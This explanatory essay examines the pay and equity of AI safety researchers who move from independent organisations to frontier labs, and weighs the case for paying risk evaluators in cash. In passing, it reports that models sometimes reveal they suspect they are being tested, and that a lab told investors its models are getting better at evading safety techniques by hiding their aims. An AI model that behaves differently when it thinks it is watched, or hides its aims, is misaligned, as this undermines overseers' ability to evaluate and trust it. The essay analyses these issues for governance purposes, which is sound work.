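# Pay and equity of AI safety researchers who move from independent organisations to frontier labs

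## How safety researchers are paid before and after the move

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some work for independent organisations, meaning nonprofits, funders and public institutes that study AI risk and do not sell frontier models. One example is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Others work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A researcher who moves from an independent organisation to a lab usually goes from a salary alone to a salary plus a stake in the company, and the total amount usually changes too. Because of the stake, a finding that delays a product or frightens customers can cost the researcher money.

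That is a conflict of interest because a private interest could affect a judgement that others trust the person to make impartially, even if it never does. People who worry about AI risk disagree about the remedy. Some would have labs pay such researchers only in cash, and others would let them hold shares like their colleagues. Part of the disagreement depends on facts about pay, especially how large the stake is and how long the researcher has to keep it.

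Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in late 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. At Open Philanthropy he came to lead a team that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He joined Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model, and the written specification behind it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he discussed the objections to his decision. One was that a person may come to rely on a lab salary, or may hold equity that makes them slower to press for things that would hurt the company's business. He planned to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave, and comfortably watch Anthropic's equity lose value, but he did not think this removed the risk.

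### What a share grant consists of

Equity means shares, options and similar claims whose value depends on the company's value. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price set when the option is granted, so the holder profits only if the share price rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions, usually a period of service. Anthropic staff may hold options, restricted stock units, shares or some combination, according to Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide for the company's employees.

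The grant vests, or becomes the employee's property, gradually, commonly over four years. The first shares vest at the cliff, commonly after one year. On a four-year schedule with a one-year cliff, an employee who quits in month eleven leaves with no shares, and one who quits after two years leaves with half.

Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because they do not trade on an exchange. One way to sell them is through a tender offer, an arranged sale in which staff may sell some of their shares. OpenAI has completed a $7 billion tender offer at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to Сарычева's *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*. Some Anthropic employees also sold part of their holdings privately to investors before the company went public, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

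The larger opportunity to sell is a public listing, or initial public offering (IPO), after which anyone can buy and sell the shares on an exchange. Most staff still have to wait, because a lock-up agreement bars employees and early investors from selling for some months after the listing. The lock-up is meant to prevent too many shares being sold at once. *Shares Eligible For Future Sale*, a drafting guide from the law firm Cooley, includes the standard warning that later sales by existing holders may push the price down. A safety researcher who wants to sell her shares to end a conflict of interest may therefore not be allowed to.

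### Pay on each side

METR advertises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs". The benefits on METR's *Careers* page include health insurance and a retirement contribution that matches the employee's own up to 8% of salary. The page does not list equity, and METR, as a nonprofit, has no shares to give. Two older METR advertisements give pay ranges for jobs outside research, $275,000 to $315,000 in *Head of People* and $150,000 to $200,000 in *Technical Recruiter*. These ranges are a rough guide to what METR can afford, and are probably too low for a senior researcher in 2026. METR competes with the labs for engineers, so its pay is unlikely to be typical of smaller nonprofits or government institutes.

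Fortune (2025) reported in June 2025 that top AI researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind earned "high six- or low seven-figure salaries". That range covers the most sought-after researchers of every kind, and a safety researcher who moves from a nonprofit may well earn less. Informal estimates from a year earlier were $800,000 to $900,000 a year for mid-level engineers and researchers at the large labs, with about two thirds of it in equity. Those numbers are old for this market and are only useful as an order of magnitude.

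Anthropic sets pay by level and role and does not negotiate individual offers, according to Built In, a site that profiles employers. A new hire with rare skills is therefore less likely to get an unusual package. The policy may also make it harder for a new hire with ethical concerns to ask for a different mix of cash and shares, though an employer could include that choice in its pay bands.

METR's advertisement gives base pay, so it is best compared with the cash part of a lab's package. If two thirds of an $850,000 package is equity, the cash part is about $283,000, which falls inside the range that METR once offered its head of people. A researcher who moves from METR to a lab might therefore see little change in salary. On these limited figures, equity accounts for nearly all of the difference in pay.

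A researcher paid by an independent organisation may still have a financial stake in the AI industry. Carlsmith mentioned that he already owned various public stocks whose value moves with the industry. But a person can sell those on any trading day, and their value does not depend on the fortunes of a single lab.

### An illustration of the exposure

Suppose a researcher joins a lab on $850,000 a year, two thirds of it in equity. Over four years she receives about $283,000 a year in cash and a total of about $2.27 million in shares, valued at the price on the day she joined. If the company's value grows to five times its original level and she has sold nothing, her shares are worth $11.3 million. If the company then loses 30% of its value, she loses $3.4 million, which equals twelve years of her cash salary.

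Most of this loss is due to the earlier rise in the company's value. If the value had stayed flat before it, the same 30% fall would have cost her $680,000, or 2.4 years of cash salary. She therefore has the most to lose at a company that has done very well since she joined, and that company's decisions about its models are also likely to matter most.

A fivefold rise is possible, but few companies grow that much. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it listed fourteen months later, roughly eight times as much. The gain per share was somewhat smaller because the company issued new shares. Someone who joins at $1.5 trillion has much less reason to expect such growth.

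The sum leaves out tax and treats four years of equity as one grant at the starting price. If the lab instead made a new grant each year at the current price, she would have fewer shares and less exposure to the share price. Options would increase her exposure. An option to buy a share at the starting price of $1 is worth $4 to someone who exercises it when the share is at $5, but $2.50 if the share drops back to $3.50. That 30% fall in the share price reduces the option's value by 37.5%.

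### Where the share listings stand

Anthropic is now a public company. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which American regulators review before a company may sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, noted that in September the company was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. It listed a little later, at a slightly lower valuation. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on 26 October, and Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the ticker ANT.

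Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, reports that the company's 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion at the offer price of $83, or about $44 million each. The total appears to leave out the seven co-founders. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which draws on the prospectus, reports that current and former staff other than the co-founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. If that is a tenth of what they own, all their shares are worth about $261 billion, which is in the same range as Fore's figure.

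The average holding is a poor guide to what a recent arrival has, because it is pulled up by early hires, at least 400 of whom, Fore notes, hold $100 million or more. A researcher who left a nonprofit in 2026 received her grant at a far higher share price, and her first shares may not have vested yet.

Staff have so far been able to sell only a small part of their stock. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% on the first trading day, and Fore reports that another 35% becomes eligible after the company publishes its 2026 results. Under the wider lock-up, MarketWatch reports that up to 303 million shares will be released on 15 December, another 303 million on 5 January, and 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February. About 1.7 billion more will be released just after the annual results, and the rest in later batches. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, found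 that published calendars agree on the first three of these dates but differ on the fourth. The releases before the annual results seem to be mainly for other holders, since Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until next spring.

The ban on gifts matters to anyone who hopes to end the conflict by donating the stock. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic encourages such donations by matching them at up to three to one. For now, a safety researcher at Anthropic who wants to get rid of her shares has to keep most of them.

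The table applies those terms to the researcher in the illustration. The assumptions are that the percentages cover her whole holding, that she sells every share she is allowed to sell, and that the share price stays constant until the 30% fall.

| Her position | Value of the holding | Cost of a 30% fall | In years of cash salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's value unchanged since she joined | $2.27 million | $0.68 million | 2.4 |
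| After a fivefold rise, nothing sold | $11.3 million | $3.4 million | 12 |
| After selling 10% on the first trading day | $10.2 million | $3.06 million | 10.8 |
| After selling a further 35% following the annual results | $6.2 million | $1.87 million | 6.6 |

On these assumptions, even a researcher who sells at every opportunity would lose more than six years' salary from a fall of that size in the spring of 2027.

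Anthropic's shares have already fallen by nearly that much. They first traded at $111.50, closed at $82.79 on 25 November, a drop of 26%, and closed at $111.78 on 2 December, by Lee's figures. An employee with the average holding lost about $15 million on paper in the first week and regained it in the second. Lee attributes the large swings to the small proportion of the company's shares available to trade, about 8.6%. A researcher at a newly listed lab will therefore see her wealth fluctuate for reasons unconnected with safety, and the effect of any one safety decision may be hard to isolate.

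OpenAI remains private. It is preparing its own offering, but the date has slipped towards 2027, as Nolan noted. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the present an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Most recently, in early November, its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Until the listing, OpenAI's researchers depend mainly on tender offers to turn shares into cash. Their shares have no daily price, but a serious safety problem in the months before the listing could delay it, and researchers would have to wait longer to sell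 freely.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares have traded publicly for two decades, so staff who receive Alphabet stock can generally sell it once it vests. Alphabet also earns most of its money from older businesses such as search advertising, so a delay to one AI model should move its share price less than the same delay would move Anthropic's. But Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to Bloomberg figures that Dina cites, so Alphabet shareholders also have a small interest in Anthropic's success.

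### Who moves, and in which direction

Public announcements such as Carlsmith's show that people make the move, but they are a bad basis for estimating how many do, because researchers who write for the public are more likely to explain a move than engineers who change jobs. A useful count would cover everyone who leaves the main independent organisations in a given year and where they go. It would also need to count risk evaluators separately, since their judgement helps decide whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release. Carlsmith's job is to help shape how Claude behaves, which is safety work but does not obviously include a say in whether to release it.

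Carlsmith took seriously the complaint that Anthropic already absorbs too much of the AI safety community's talent. He listed the possible harms: people thinking alike, reluctance to criticise Anthropic in public, and too much depending on one company. He concluded that he was "biting the bullet" and adding to the concentration. This insider's worry is decent evidence that enough researchers move to Anthropic for people in the field to notice, but it doesn't establish a rate, and it is little evidence about OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

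People also leave the labs. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and staff sometimes leave in protest, as the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. A researcher who returns to a nonprofit may keep vested shares in the lab, which would give the nonprofit a conflict of interest that doesn't appear in its payroll.

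## The case for paying those who judge risk in cash

The argument for cash pay is only a few sentences long. Adam Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. AI companies pay nearly all their staff largely in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release.
2. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models.
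3. So the people whose job is to raise the alarm could lose huge sums by raising it.
4. A company could avoid this conflict of interest by paying those people in cash instead.

The proposal is most naturally read as changing the form of pay but not the amount. If a lab offers nothing in place of shares, a researcher who turns them down may give up two thirds of her income, and few people would do that.

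Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the proposal also needs a rule against buying them. Otherwise, an evaluator could spend her cash salary on Anthropic stock and have the same conflict of interest again.

### Why good character is not enough

In 2025, in the discussion of Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, a reader objected that anyone whose judgement money can sway should not have the job in the first place. Scholl replied that people can barely measure or reduce the risk from AI, so it will rarely be obvious in a given case that human survival is at stake or that stopping would help. When the evidence is that unclear, Scholl argued, even honourable people tend to rationalise.

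Suppose an evaluator tests a model and it behaves well, but its written reasoning shows that it suspected a test. Coxon, the engineer who left Anthropic in protest, called this "just a daily fact" of work with current models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A competent evaluator could defend either throwing out the result or treating the suspicion as a quirk that probably made no difference. Even someone who would never take a bribe might choose the reading that lets the launch go ahead.

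This problem may get worse. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their aims. The company also said that its ability to measure their alignment, meaning how far their behaviour matches what people intend, "may decline as a result".

The argument therefore applies to anyone who holds the job, even an evaluator with a record of honesty, and does not assume that anyone is greedy. It depends on the psychological claim that a financial stake can shift someone's judgement without their noticing, which experiments can test.

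### Does a safety finding lower the value of the shares?

Scholl wrote only that the equity "seems likely to decline", and this is the weakest part of the argument. If an evaluator keeps quiet about a danger and the model later causes a disaster, the shares could fall much further than they would have after a delay. That possibility gives an evaluator who owns shares a financial reason to speak up.

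Suppose, for illustration, that a company is worth $1.5 trillion and that delaying a model's release would cost its shareholders 5% of that, or $75 billion. Releasing the model now carries a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out the company, and the delay would remove that risk entirely. Shareholders gain from the delay if *p* is above 5% and lose if it is below.

But a disaster would also hurt people who own no shares. If the total damage is $15 trillion and the delay still costs $75 billion, the world as a whole gains from the delay whenever *p* is above 0.5%. For any risk between 0.5% and 5%, the evaluator ought to raise the alarm but will lose money if she does.

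The gap exists because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, however much harm the company does. Nolan noted that Anthropic's prospectus warns that a catastrophe could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. The larger the possible disaster, the wider the range of risks that an evaluator who owns shares has a financial reason to accept, even though they are bad for society overall. Extinction would also make the shares worthless, but evaluators already have a reason to avoid being killed, and owning shares adds little to it.

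A researcher's incentives also depend on when she sells her shares. If she plans to sell next spring, she would lose money from a delay this winter but might not lose any from a disaster in 2028. Anthropic's lock-up stops her from selling to end the conflict of interest, but it also gives her more reason to care about what happens later. So if a lab does pay its evaluators in shares, there is a case for making them hold the shares for years.

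There is little evidence from the market, partly because Anthropic has been public for only about two weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

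That looks like a counterexample to Scholl, but I would not be much moved by it, 

because investors learned of a precaution and not of a danger. Amodei said that no specific incident lay behind the decision, as Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which may have moved the price by themselves. And the shares rose 35% between 25 November and 2 December, so a 7% move in that week is hard to pin on any one cause. A better test would be an unexpected evaluation result that blocked a release, announced on a day with no other news.

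People who advise investors seem to expect the effect Scholl predicted. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* told buyers to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. That status could lead some investors to discount the stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

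Academic work is less direct. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts news about AI risk into seven domains, including system safety and failures, and tests whether exposure to such news affects stock returns. Its pricing tests covered four of these domains and found clear differences between them. But much of the news behind the largest peaks concerned laws and government policy, and a market-wide study cannot show what happens to one lab's shares when its own staff find a problem.

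The size of the effect should depend on what the finding would stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement (using AI models to build more capable ones) and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If investors bought the shares on that basis, a finding that the company cannot safely continue would remove much of what they paid for. Scholl's premise is probably right about such a finding, but doubtful for one that delays a single release by a few weeks.

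### Who would be covered

Scholl's post mentions both "nearly all AI company staff" and "risk evaluators", and a commenter asked whether these were the same people. The reply was that the evaluators are a much smaller group, most obviously company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers (who attack a model to find its failings).

The case for cash is simplest for evaluators and red-teamers, because other people rely on their findings almost as measurements. But paying them in cash does nothing about colleagues who own shares and would rather not listen. Another commenter thought a key question was how much of the problem comes from evaluators failing to warn of risks, and how much from the rest of the company failing to take their warnings seriously.

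Extending the rule to all technical and policy staff would also cover the colleagues of those who judge risk, and one commenter said they would feel far more comfortable if none of these people held equity. The argument for this is different, because most engineers never rule on whether a model is safe. The worry is that a shared financial interest affects what people across the company find plausible. That is harder to establish, since people who work together tend to share assumptions anyway.

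Scholl's reasoning applies most strongly to leaders, because they make the final decisions and often own the most stock. But switching their pay to cash would reduce their financial stake the least, because a founder's wealth is mostly in shares that she already owns. To remove that stake, she would have to sell the shares or give them away.

Anthropic's structure at least makes it conceivable to pay those who judge risk in cash. According to the company's prospectus, its co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single special share with no economic rights, so their voting power does not come from their wealth. Investors would probably object, since they usually want a chief executive to gain and lose along with them.

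### Cost, and the trouble with changing roles

One commenter on Scholl's post doubted that the labs could afford to replace equity with cash. Equity makes up about two thirds of pay, so replacing it for a thousand mid-level researchers would cost about $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations, and that a successful company can raise the cash by selling more shares to investors.

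Recent figures make the objection weaker still, at least for Anthropic. The company recorded $1.07 billion of stock-based pay in the third quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses*, 2026). At that rate, stock-based pay averages about $800,000 a year for each of 5,300 employees. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month. If that total includes shares, equity still makes up about two thirds of pay, as the commenter assumed in 2024.

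Paying a hundred evaluators an extra $800,000 each in cash would cost $80 million a year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17.0 billion, so the extra pay would be roughly 0.1% of a year's revenue at that rate. Even switching the entire staff to cash would cost about $4.3 billion a year, and Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing.

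These sums use the shares' accounting cost, but a recruit may think the shares are worth much more. Someone who took cash instead of Anthropic shares in September 2025 missed a rise of several hundred per cent. To hire that person for cash, a lab might have had to offer much more than the shares were worth at the time.

Deciding who counts as an evaluator is also hard. The company would have to state who runs the risk evaluations, who decides whether to release, and how much say other employees have. One commenter replied that a lab ought to settle those questions anyway, which seems right. The commenter accepted that a separate pay scheme would make it harder for people to move into or out of such a role.

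That friction could be expensive. Nolan reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Suppose 100 of these staff each hold a half-vested grant worth $11.3 million, the value of the researcher's grant in the earlier illustration after a fivefold rise. Buying out the unvested halves would cost the company about $565 million, several times the yearly cost of paying 100 evaluators in cash. Few people would agree to move if the company cancelled their unvested shares without paying for them, but letting them keep the shares would make the conflict of interest last for years.

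Equity kept from a previous employer creates the same problem. When Coxon left Anthropic, he still had equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. An evaluator with equity in a competitor could gain from a finding that slows her own company down.

### Windfall equity

A commenter on Scholl's post pointed out that cash has a drawback too, because someone who has already been paid has no financial stake in how AI turns out. The commenter was more interested in making the people who control or finance AI development personally liable for harm. Another suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then award them a huge prize. That would shut out competent people who have no other income, and those who took the job might depend on money from someone with other aims.

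"Windfall equity" is a more developed version of the idea, though the proposal is still only one sentence long. It would pay out only if the company, or anyone else, produces AI that safely makes the world massively better. Ordinary shares, by contrast, can pay well even when a profitable product is harmful.

It is difficult to decide who would judge whether AI has been safe, because there is no agreed test and a system that behaves well for five years may fail in the sixth. *The Windfall Clause*, an older proposal with a similar name, avoids this problem because it asks AI companies to commit in advance to donating a large part of any extremely large profits, which accountants can measure.

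If the company's board made the ruling, it would be judging its own work. A government or an outside panel would be more independent, but would have to rely partly on safety reports written by people waiting for the payout. Those people would have a reason to report that all was well, which is the problem Scholl wanted to remove.

The evaluator's incentives also depend on whether the success must be the company's own. If it must, an evaluator who stops the company's work may lose her payout, much as she would lose money on ordinary shares, and she has a reason to want her employer to succeed before its competitors. *A windfall clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises a similar worry about windfall clauses. If anyone's success counts, that incentive mostly disappears, but her pay also depends much less on her own work. Plain cash looks better than either version until someone can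 explain how the judging would work.

### What the labs have done

As of early December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have adopted a cash-only rule for its risk evaluators. When Scholl wrote, job advertisements at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggested that even safety staff received equity. Anthropic was still granting shares to researchers in 2026. Coxon told Axios that staff must stay six months before their stock vests, and that he left after four.

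Anthropic applies the principle to one group, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The company's prospectus calls the trustees "financially disinterested". They do not test models, however, and Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not a safety body. He adds that the founders and employees can together overrule it, and most of those people own shares.

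A lab could also have risk judged by people with no stake in the company if it let in evaluators whom someone else pays. In his November essay, Amodei called for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept them whether or not its rivals do. If a government or a nonprofit paid their salaries, they would need no shares in the company, and the lab would not have to change anyone's contract.

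## The case for letting safety researchers hold equity

Until a frontier lab adopts Scholl's proposal, safety researchers who join it have to decide for themselves what to do about their shares. Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, has given the fullest public account of such a decision. He agreed with most of Scholl's worry but accepted the equity.

### Carlsmith's decision

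Carlsmith announced the move on 3 November, about two weeks before he started. Money was one of many concerns he raised, and he gave it only a couple of sentences. In a footnote he added that people with influence over a lab's safety decisions can directly affect how the lab trades safety against the value of its equity, a power that outside investors in AI stocks lack.

Carlsmith's other views in the announcement make the conflict look larger. He thought the technology that companies like Anthropic are building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no developer had an adequate plan for the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and that he wished he were more confident it would. Few decisions would hurt the share price more, so the choice he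 most wants Anthropic to be able to make would also cost its shareholders, including him, a great deal of money.

Under the announcement, Scholl asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real and said it could do harm in two ways. An evaluator's shares might bias her into sincerely concluding that a dangerous model is safe. Or she might judge the danger correctly but still put her interests as a shareholder above the good of the world. He thought refusing equity would go far towards preventing both, but someone on a cash salary may also keep quiet for fear of annoying people and losing the job.

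Cash and shares give an evaluator somewhat different incentives. A salary gives her a reason to please her managers, while shares give her a reason to protect the company's value. If her managers really want to hear bad news, an evaluator on a salary has little to fear from delivering it, but one with shares still loses money.

Carlsmith weighed the conflict against the size of the sum, which was large enough "that I don't turn it down casually". Some of the money could go to charity. He guessed that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers, should be glad that various Anthropic employees, including some leaders and safety staff, had kept their equity. That would depend on how much those employees gave, and to what. He also listed things he wanted partly for himself: security, freedom to change careers, the ability to fund his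 own projects, more time, help for his family and perhaps children. He wrote that he cared about both kinds of reason and was giving weight to both.

People in this debate rarely say that they want the money for personal reasons. Most people would want it for similar reasons, and a lab that hired only researchers who didn't would have few to choose from. But these reasons also make the conflict of interest serious, because a researcher who would miss the money has something to lose when the share price falls.

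Carlsmith planned to accept the equity and the conflict of interest for now, keep thinking, and discuss the matter with colleagues and friends. He might later give up the shares, or find a more complicated remedy, if his role or influence, the wider AI situation, or his view of the costs and benefits changed. He noted that the conflict would begin before any shares vested, because he could expect to receive them if he stayed.

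There is a good argument for waiting, because in November 2025 he didn't yet know how much influence he would have, and a refusal would have been hard to reverse. But waiting means he already holds the stake when he decides whether to divest. Divesting also becomes more expensive if the company does well, and a grant made around the time he joined is probably now worth several times as much.

The lock-up adds to the delay, though an employee in his position could probably still turn down unvested shares. A plan of this kind would be more convincing if it named the event that would trigger divestment, such as gaining a say in whether to release a model, because otherwise it is easy to postpone divesting year after year.

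### Four pay policies

Carlsmith had another reason to hesitate. Part of the value of refusing equity would lie in the example it set, and he was not sure which example would be best. He separated four questions that people tend to run together:

1. Should labs pay everyone in cash, so that no employee holds equity?
2. If not, should they pay safety staff in cash while keeping the total comparable to what other staff receive?
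3. If labs do neither, should they pay safety staff substantially less than other staff?
4. If labs change nothing, should other people put informal pressure on safety staff to take a large pay cut by declining their shares?

The table shows how these policies would affect the researcher from the earlier illustration, who joins on $850,000 a year, two thirds of it in equity. A lab that pays safety staff less is assumed to do so by dropping their shares and offering nothing in return.

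| Policy | Her yearly pay | Her stake | Her colleagues' stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for everyone | $850,000 in cash | None | None |
| Equal-value cash for safety staff | $850,000 in cash | None | Unchanged |
| Lower pay for safety staff | $283,000 in cash | None | Unchanged |
| Informal pressure to decline shares | $283,000 if she gives in, $850,000 if she does not | None if she gives in | Unchanged |

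Someone can consistently support replacing equity with cash of equal value and oppose lower pay. Both remove the researcher's stake, so lower pay does no more to reduce the conflict of interest. But it does change who takes the job. Carlsmith pointed out that it would make safety roles less attractive than capabilities roles, which involve making models more powerful. The researchers most likely to switch to capabilities are those who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money. He thought many strong AI researchers might fit that description, and that more would as safety became more prominent.

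By the table's figures, a researcher with both kinds of offer from the same lab would give up $567,000 a year to work on safety. The lab would save that money, but its safety team would probably get worse. A lab needs evaluators who are good at finding problems as well as people who care about them, even if some people would welcome a pay cut as a test of commitment.

Informal pressure to give up equity has a different flaw. It works best on researchers who already worry about the conflict of interest, and they may well be the least likely to let money sway them. Colleagues who see no problem with equity will ignore the pressure and keep their shares. The lab ends up paying its most scrupulous staff the least, without changing the incentives of the evaluators who most need a remedy.

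Still, pressure is the only one of these policies that outsiders can apply without anyone's permission. Forum readers can ask a new employee an awkward question even though they have no control over Anthropic's pay scheme. Scholl's comment had some effect on Carlsmith, who called it "a good nudge to think more seriously" about his position.

A researcher who declines shares and receives nothing in exchange shows that at least one good candidate will work for a third of the usual package, which an employer could take as an argument for lower pay. Someone who wants labs to replace shares with cash of equal value would do better to ask for that openly, perhaps along with other safety staff, since Anthropic does not negotiate individual offers.

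### Friends, status and where people live

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, defended holding equity in the same discussion. As of October 2024 Thomas worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and so was probably not a risk evaluator. Thomas's claim under Carlsmith's post was that equity had very little effect on Thomas's own decisions, for five reasons:

- Pledging half of the equity to charity had felt like an easy decision, and Thomas did not remember personal wealth being much of a factor.
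- Other employees would probably give to similar causes from a far larger pool of shares. Thomas therefore already had "99% as much" charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed, with or without shares of Thomas's own.
- When arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money, Thomas could not recall ever thinking about the shares.
- Someone whose equity really steered them would put much more effort into reducing their taxes.
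- A person's social and professional surroundings distort their views far more. The choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco, Thomas thought, easily matters ten times as much as the shares.

Another reader objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so Thomas never thinking about the money is weak evidence. Thomas agreed that outsiders had good reason to find this plausible, and admitted to other pressures, including a secure, high-status job, a fear of saying something wrong or hurting people's feelings, and the appeal of being in the know. But Thomas remained sure that the shares were only a "tiny tiny fraction" of the total.

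The third reason is fair evidence against the first of Carlsmith's two kinds of harm, knowingly preferring a higher share price to a safer model, because Thomas would probably have noticed doing that. It is poor evidence against the second, a bias that works unnoticed. The point about taxes has the same limit, because a person can be careless about tax and still find a reassuring test result a little easier to believe.

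The point about other people's donations is better, but it supports a conclusion that Thomas may not want. An evaluator who takes only cash still has a reason to want the company to do well if she hopes her colleagues' shares will one day fund causes she cares about. That supports using evaluators with no ties to the company at least as much as it supports letting employees hold equity. The point also applies only to money that people mean to give away, and Carlsmith wanted the money partly for personal reasons.

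Thomas could well be right about social surroundings. Colleagues affect which arguments a researcher hears, which ones sound foolish and which problems seem urgent. A team whose method appears to work also has little reason to discuss how it might fail. Carlsmith had raised this worry in his announcement, noting that a company can be an echo chamber. He was glad to have published many of his main views on AI before joining and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed. But he would not promise that nothing he learned would move him closer to his new colleagues' views, since some of those views might be true.

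Nobody in the discussion measured either effect, and the factor of ten is Thomas's impression. Independent organisations have social pressures too. A researcher at a nonprofit whose friends all expect a catastrophe may find it awkward to report that a model looks safe.

One reader accepted that friends and colleagues may bias people more than equity does but concluded, contrary to Thomas, that a researcher should decline the equity and also have an explicit plan for dealing with the influence of the people they spend time with. The reader wanted pessimists about AI to make such a plan too, but thought it reasonable to hold people to a higher standard when their company's product might destroy the world.

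That seems the better conclusion, mainly because equity is much easier to deal with than the social bias. Thomas conceded that a larger social bias is no direct argument against removing the financial one, but thought there was "so much lower hanging fruit". It is hard to see what would be easier. A lab can change the form of a researcher's pay with one contract, but it can't give her new friends, and if she moved from San Francisco to Lisbon to escape the local consensus she might lose touch with the work. The social bias may also be partly financial in origin, because people who all own shares will find it easier to agree that the next model is probably fine.

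### Whether colleagues will listen

Some people think a safety researcher's equity can be an advantage, not just a drawback that might be worth tolerating. A commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* raised a two-part objection to Scholl's proposal, which they called the strongest they knew.

If an evaluator owns as much stock as her colleagues, she stands to lose as much as they do when she calls for a release to be stopped, so they have reason to believe she means it. Colleagues may also feel more loyalty to an evaluator who is employed on ordinary terms. They may be less inclined to see her as the agent of a rival "AI safety" tribe, and more inclined to respect a decision that hurts the company.

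The average Anthropic employee has about $44 million in shares at the offer price, so an evaluator's finding that took 10% off the price would mean a paper loss of $4.4 million. An evaluator with only a salary would be asking thousands of colleagues to accept such losses while she lost nothing. A reader of Carlsmith's post imagined an evaluator with shares telling colleagues that the finding is bad for her equity as well as theirs, that they are "in the same boat", and that they still have to do what's right.

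Psychologists have studied something close to the membership argument. In what they call the intergroup sensitivity effect, people take criticism of their group less defensively from a fellow member than from an outsider. According to *Rules of engagement*, an earlier experiment by Hornsey and colleagues found this difference for criticism but not for praise.

In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, Hornsey and Imani ran three experiments on whether insiders' criticism meets less defensiveness because of their identity or because they seem more experienced. In the first two, Australians who criticised Australia met less defensiveness than foreigners did, however much experience of the country the foreigners had. If labs work the same way, an outside evaluator who knows a company's models very well could still meet more defensiveness than an employee would.

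The effect also appeared in a larger, preregistered experiment by Thürmer and McCrea (2021), which counts as a successful replication of *Beyond motivated reasoning*. They noted that most of the classic studies had too few participants and relied on self-reports with no consequences. In their experiment, the effect was even larger when participants judged criticism of a group they did not belong to. People may therefore be enforcing a general rule that outsiders should not criticise, as well as defending their own side.

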